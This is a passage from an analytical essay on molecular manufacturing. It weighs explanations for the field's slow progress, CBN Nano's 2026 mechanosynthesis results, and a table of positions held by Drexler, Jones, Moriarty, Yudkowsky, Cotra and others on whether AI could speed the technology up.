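Drexler and Jones explain the slow progress differently. In *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), Drexler blamed attitudes, saying that scientists widely misunderstood whether such systems were feasible, that projects aimed at shorter-term goals, and that hardly anyone coordinated the work. In *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (GiveWell, 2014), Jones blamed the science. He estimated that governments and companies had put around £1 billion into scanning tunnelling microscopy.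 Eigler's work with single atoms attracted interest and money, but the funding dried up when the hoped-for advances did not follow. Jones also accepted that investors rarely wait more than five years for a return, and that American science, being competitive and specialised, discourages grand visions. He thought £10 million a year for ten years would probably be enough for progress.

A third explanation is that nobody knew what to do next. Jones said researchers lacked clear goals and did not understand the science needed to achieve them, which made it hard even to name milestones. Snodin added that the first few steps have little commercial value, so companies have no reason to take them unless they believe in the later ones.

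The history of CBN Nano offers some support for both Drexler and Jones. Damian Allis, a computational chemist at the company, recounts it on his website in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. In 2008 he joined Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017 and turned into CBN Nano. As Drexler would have predicted, nine years of steady funding under one owner then achieved what scattered academic projects had not. But the company completed only the first few steps toward molecular manufacturing in that time, and did so on a cold silicon surface, which is consistent with what Jones would have predicted.

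How much this record matters for AI depends on which explanation is right. If neglect was the main cause, the slow progress since 1986 is a poor guide to what an AI could do, because thousands of copies of an AI would not lose interest, need a return within five years or dismiss Drexler without reading him. Missing ideas would also be less of an obstacle for an AI that reasons very well. Practical trouble in the laboratory, like the blunted tips that defeated Moriarty's diamond project, would hinder an AI about as much as it hindered people, unless the AI could avoid it by choosing a better material or instrument.

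Snodin guessed that the field had come perhaps a tenth of the way in 35 years. At that pace, the rest would take 315 years. A tenfold speed-up would cut this to about 32 years, and a hundredfold speed-up to about three. The record is therefore compatible with titotal's forecast of decades and, at a stretch, with Cotra's of a year or two. Progress was slow partly because few people were working on it. Snodin estimated well-directed spending at only $10 million to $100 million a year, so a large human programme might have gone faster even without AI.

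A missed date does not show that a design is wrong. Epoch AI points out that the writer Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years before they existed, and argues that exploratory engineering is better at finding a plausible route than at predicting when anyone will take it. Freitas and Merkle partly fit this pattern. Their schedule has so far been too optimistic, but they were right about some of the chemistry. Their computer-designed tool used germanium to release a pair of carbon atoms, as CBN Nano's working tool does.

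Sceptics have also misjudged the field, as titotal did in 2023 by calling it fairly dead. In 2022, Snodin knew about CBN Nano's project and didn't think the microscope route looked the most promising. But he also wrote that if the technical work turned out to be much easier than it seemed, this would perhaps be most likely to happen through quick progress on that route.

### After the 2026 experiments

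When the paper by Cowie and colleagues came out in May 2026, Allis, who had worked on the theory for more than 22 years, wrote on social media that the controversy over feasibility "may have found its end". Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) quotes him but describes Drexler's vision as still far from reality. The most enthusiastic verdict comes from people who expected success all along. Allis co-wrote the Cowie paper, and according to *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary on the work, Freitas and Merkle, two of the best-known believers, contributed ideas to all three of the main papers on the inverted microscope.

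Allis is right if the controversy was about whether a machine can make and break carbon bonds by position alone. But the National Research Council asked for more than that in 2006, and the four things it could not predict are a fairer test of his claim.

- **Range of reactions.** CBN Nano has shown a few: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding a pair of carbon atoms to silicon or to other carbon.
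- **Error rates.** The carbon steps fail between 3 and 16 percent of the time at 4 kelvin. Nobody has measured them at room temperature.
- **Speed.** Each step takes minutes, most of it spent on imaging.
- **Energy efficiency.** The experiments reveal nothing about it.

Twenty years after the committee wrote its report, researchers have begun to answer two of the four questions and have barely started on the others. This should raise anyone's estimate of the chance that positional chemistry with carbon works, but raise their estimate for a whole factory by much less.

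The results also count in favour of Moriarty, who preferred microscopes to the soft route and told GiveWell in 2014 that silicon looked more promising than diamond, since CBN Nano used a microscope and silicon. It is too early to judge his optimistic date for small three-dimensional objects, around 2044, and the company's carbon chains lie flat on the surface.

Forecasters have not reacted much to the news. In June 2026, Accrue's *Eccentricity*, a listing of one Manifold user's questions, showed a 32 percent chance that someone will build a Drexler-style general assembler before 2035. Fourteen people had traded on that question, so it is weak evidence of what informed people thought.

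### Who believes what

The table shows the positions of the main people and groups on each of the five links in the claim. A dash means that they take no clear position on that link in their main published statements.

| | 1. Is it possible? | 2. Could AI design it? | 3. Is there a route from today's tools? | 4. Would experiments cause little delay? | 5. Would it grow fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
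| Drexler | Yes | Yes, AI has removed a 40-year obstacle | Yes, through several generations of soft machines | Expects design to be the bottleneck, in a long chain of steps | Yes, a factory could build another in about 1,000 seconds if supplied |
| Freitas and Merkle | Yes, with many challenges left | — | Yes, with microscopes | — | Yes, though Freitas expects heat to limit it |
| Jones | In theory, but unlikely to beat living things at their own tasks | — | None known from soft machines to hard ones, but he can't rule it out | — | Doubts that factories could make weapons quickly and cheaply |
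| Moriarty | For a narrow range of materials | — | Small objects in 30 years, at best | — | Doubts that the method would scale up |
| titotal | Unsure | Doubtful, since good calculations are slow | Not as of 2023 | No, decades of work remain | — |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Yes, it is mostly a thinking problem | Yes, starting with proteins | Yes | Yes, doubling every hour or so |
| Cotra | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, through partly biological machines | Yes, a year or two in all | — |
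| Epoch AI | — | — | — | Undecided, wants someone to estimate it | Undecided, finds comparisons with animals weak |

Only Yudkowsky and Soares answer yes in every column. Drexler comes closest, but he expects many more steps. Jones and Drexler agree that soft machines are the place to start, though Jones is often treated as Drexler's opposite. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can get from soft machines to hard ones.

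Freitas, Merkle, Jones and Moriarty have spent the most time on the physics and chemistry, but they have no clear position on how much an AI could design or how much it could shorten the experiments. Cotra gives a date but no chemical route beyond a suggestion about biology.

### Two fields that rarely meet

A nanotechnologist who says "not for decades" is usually predicting what human laboratories will do with human budgets. Moriarty's forecast of 30 years for a small three-dimensional object is of this kind. He based it on how slowly microscope work had advanced and how many difficult technologies it still needed. An AI could speed up that work without reducing the number of technologies it needs. Most specialists also haven't thought much about the full technology. Moriarty told GiveWell it was hard to find nanoscientists who knew Drexler's work well. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future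 of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024), a literature review, found that older, speculative papers often dominate the literature, with too little grounding in recent advances or practical limits.

AI forecasters have thought hard about how quickly AI might improve, but few of them have a view on reaction barriers or tip stiffness. They usually treat molecular manufacturing as an example of what a very capable AI would invent. Yudkowsky knows the technical literature much better than most of them, yet he was surprised in 2023 by how brittle diamond is.

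A few people have some connection to both AI and molecular manufacturing. Snodin has a relevant PhD and explicitly included AI in his forecast. titotal simulates materials for a living, but assumed for most of the argument that AI would not suddenly become much more capable. Dario Amodei took part in Open Philanthropy's interview with Drexler in January 2015, years before he ran an AI company and wrote about how much AI could speed up science.

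Most of the people who have studied molecular manufacturing closely were attracted to the idea in the first place. Open Philanthropy admitted that its review relied heavily on Drexler's perspective because he had done so much of the work. Scientists who think the idea is hopeless seldom spend years examining it, so neither the believers' confidence nor the specialists' lack of interest is an unbiased guide to informed opinion.

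Expert opinion is therefore most useful on narrow questions. Chemists can estimate how long a new molecular tool takes to make, and microscopists can judge which faults an operator could find and undo, even if they have never thought about superintelligence. People who measure AI performance can estimate how many designs an AI could evaluate in a day and how often its predictions are correct. Forecasting how soon molecular manufacturing could follow superintelligence requires both kinds of estimate, and nobody with both kinds of knowledge has yet made a detailed forecast.
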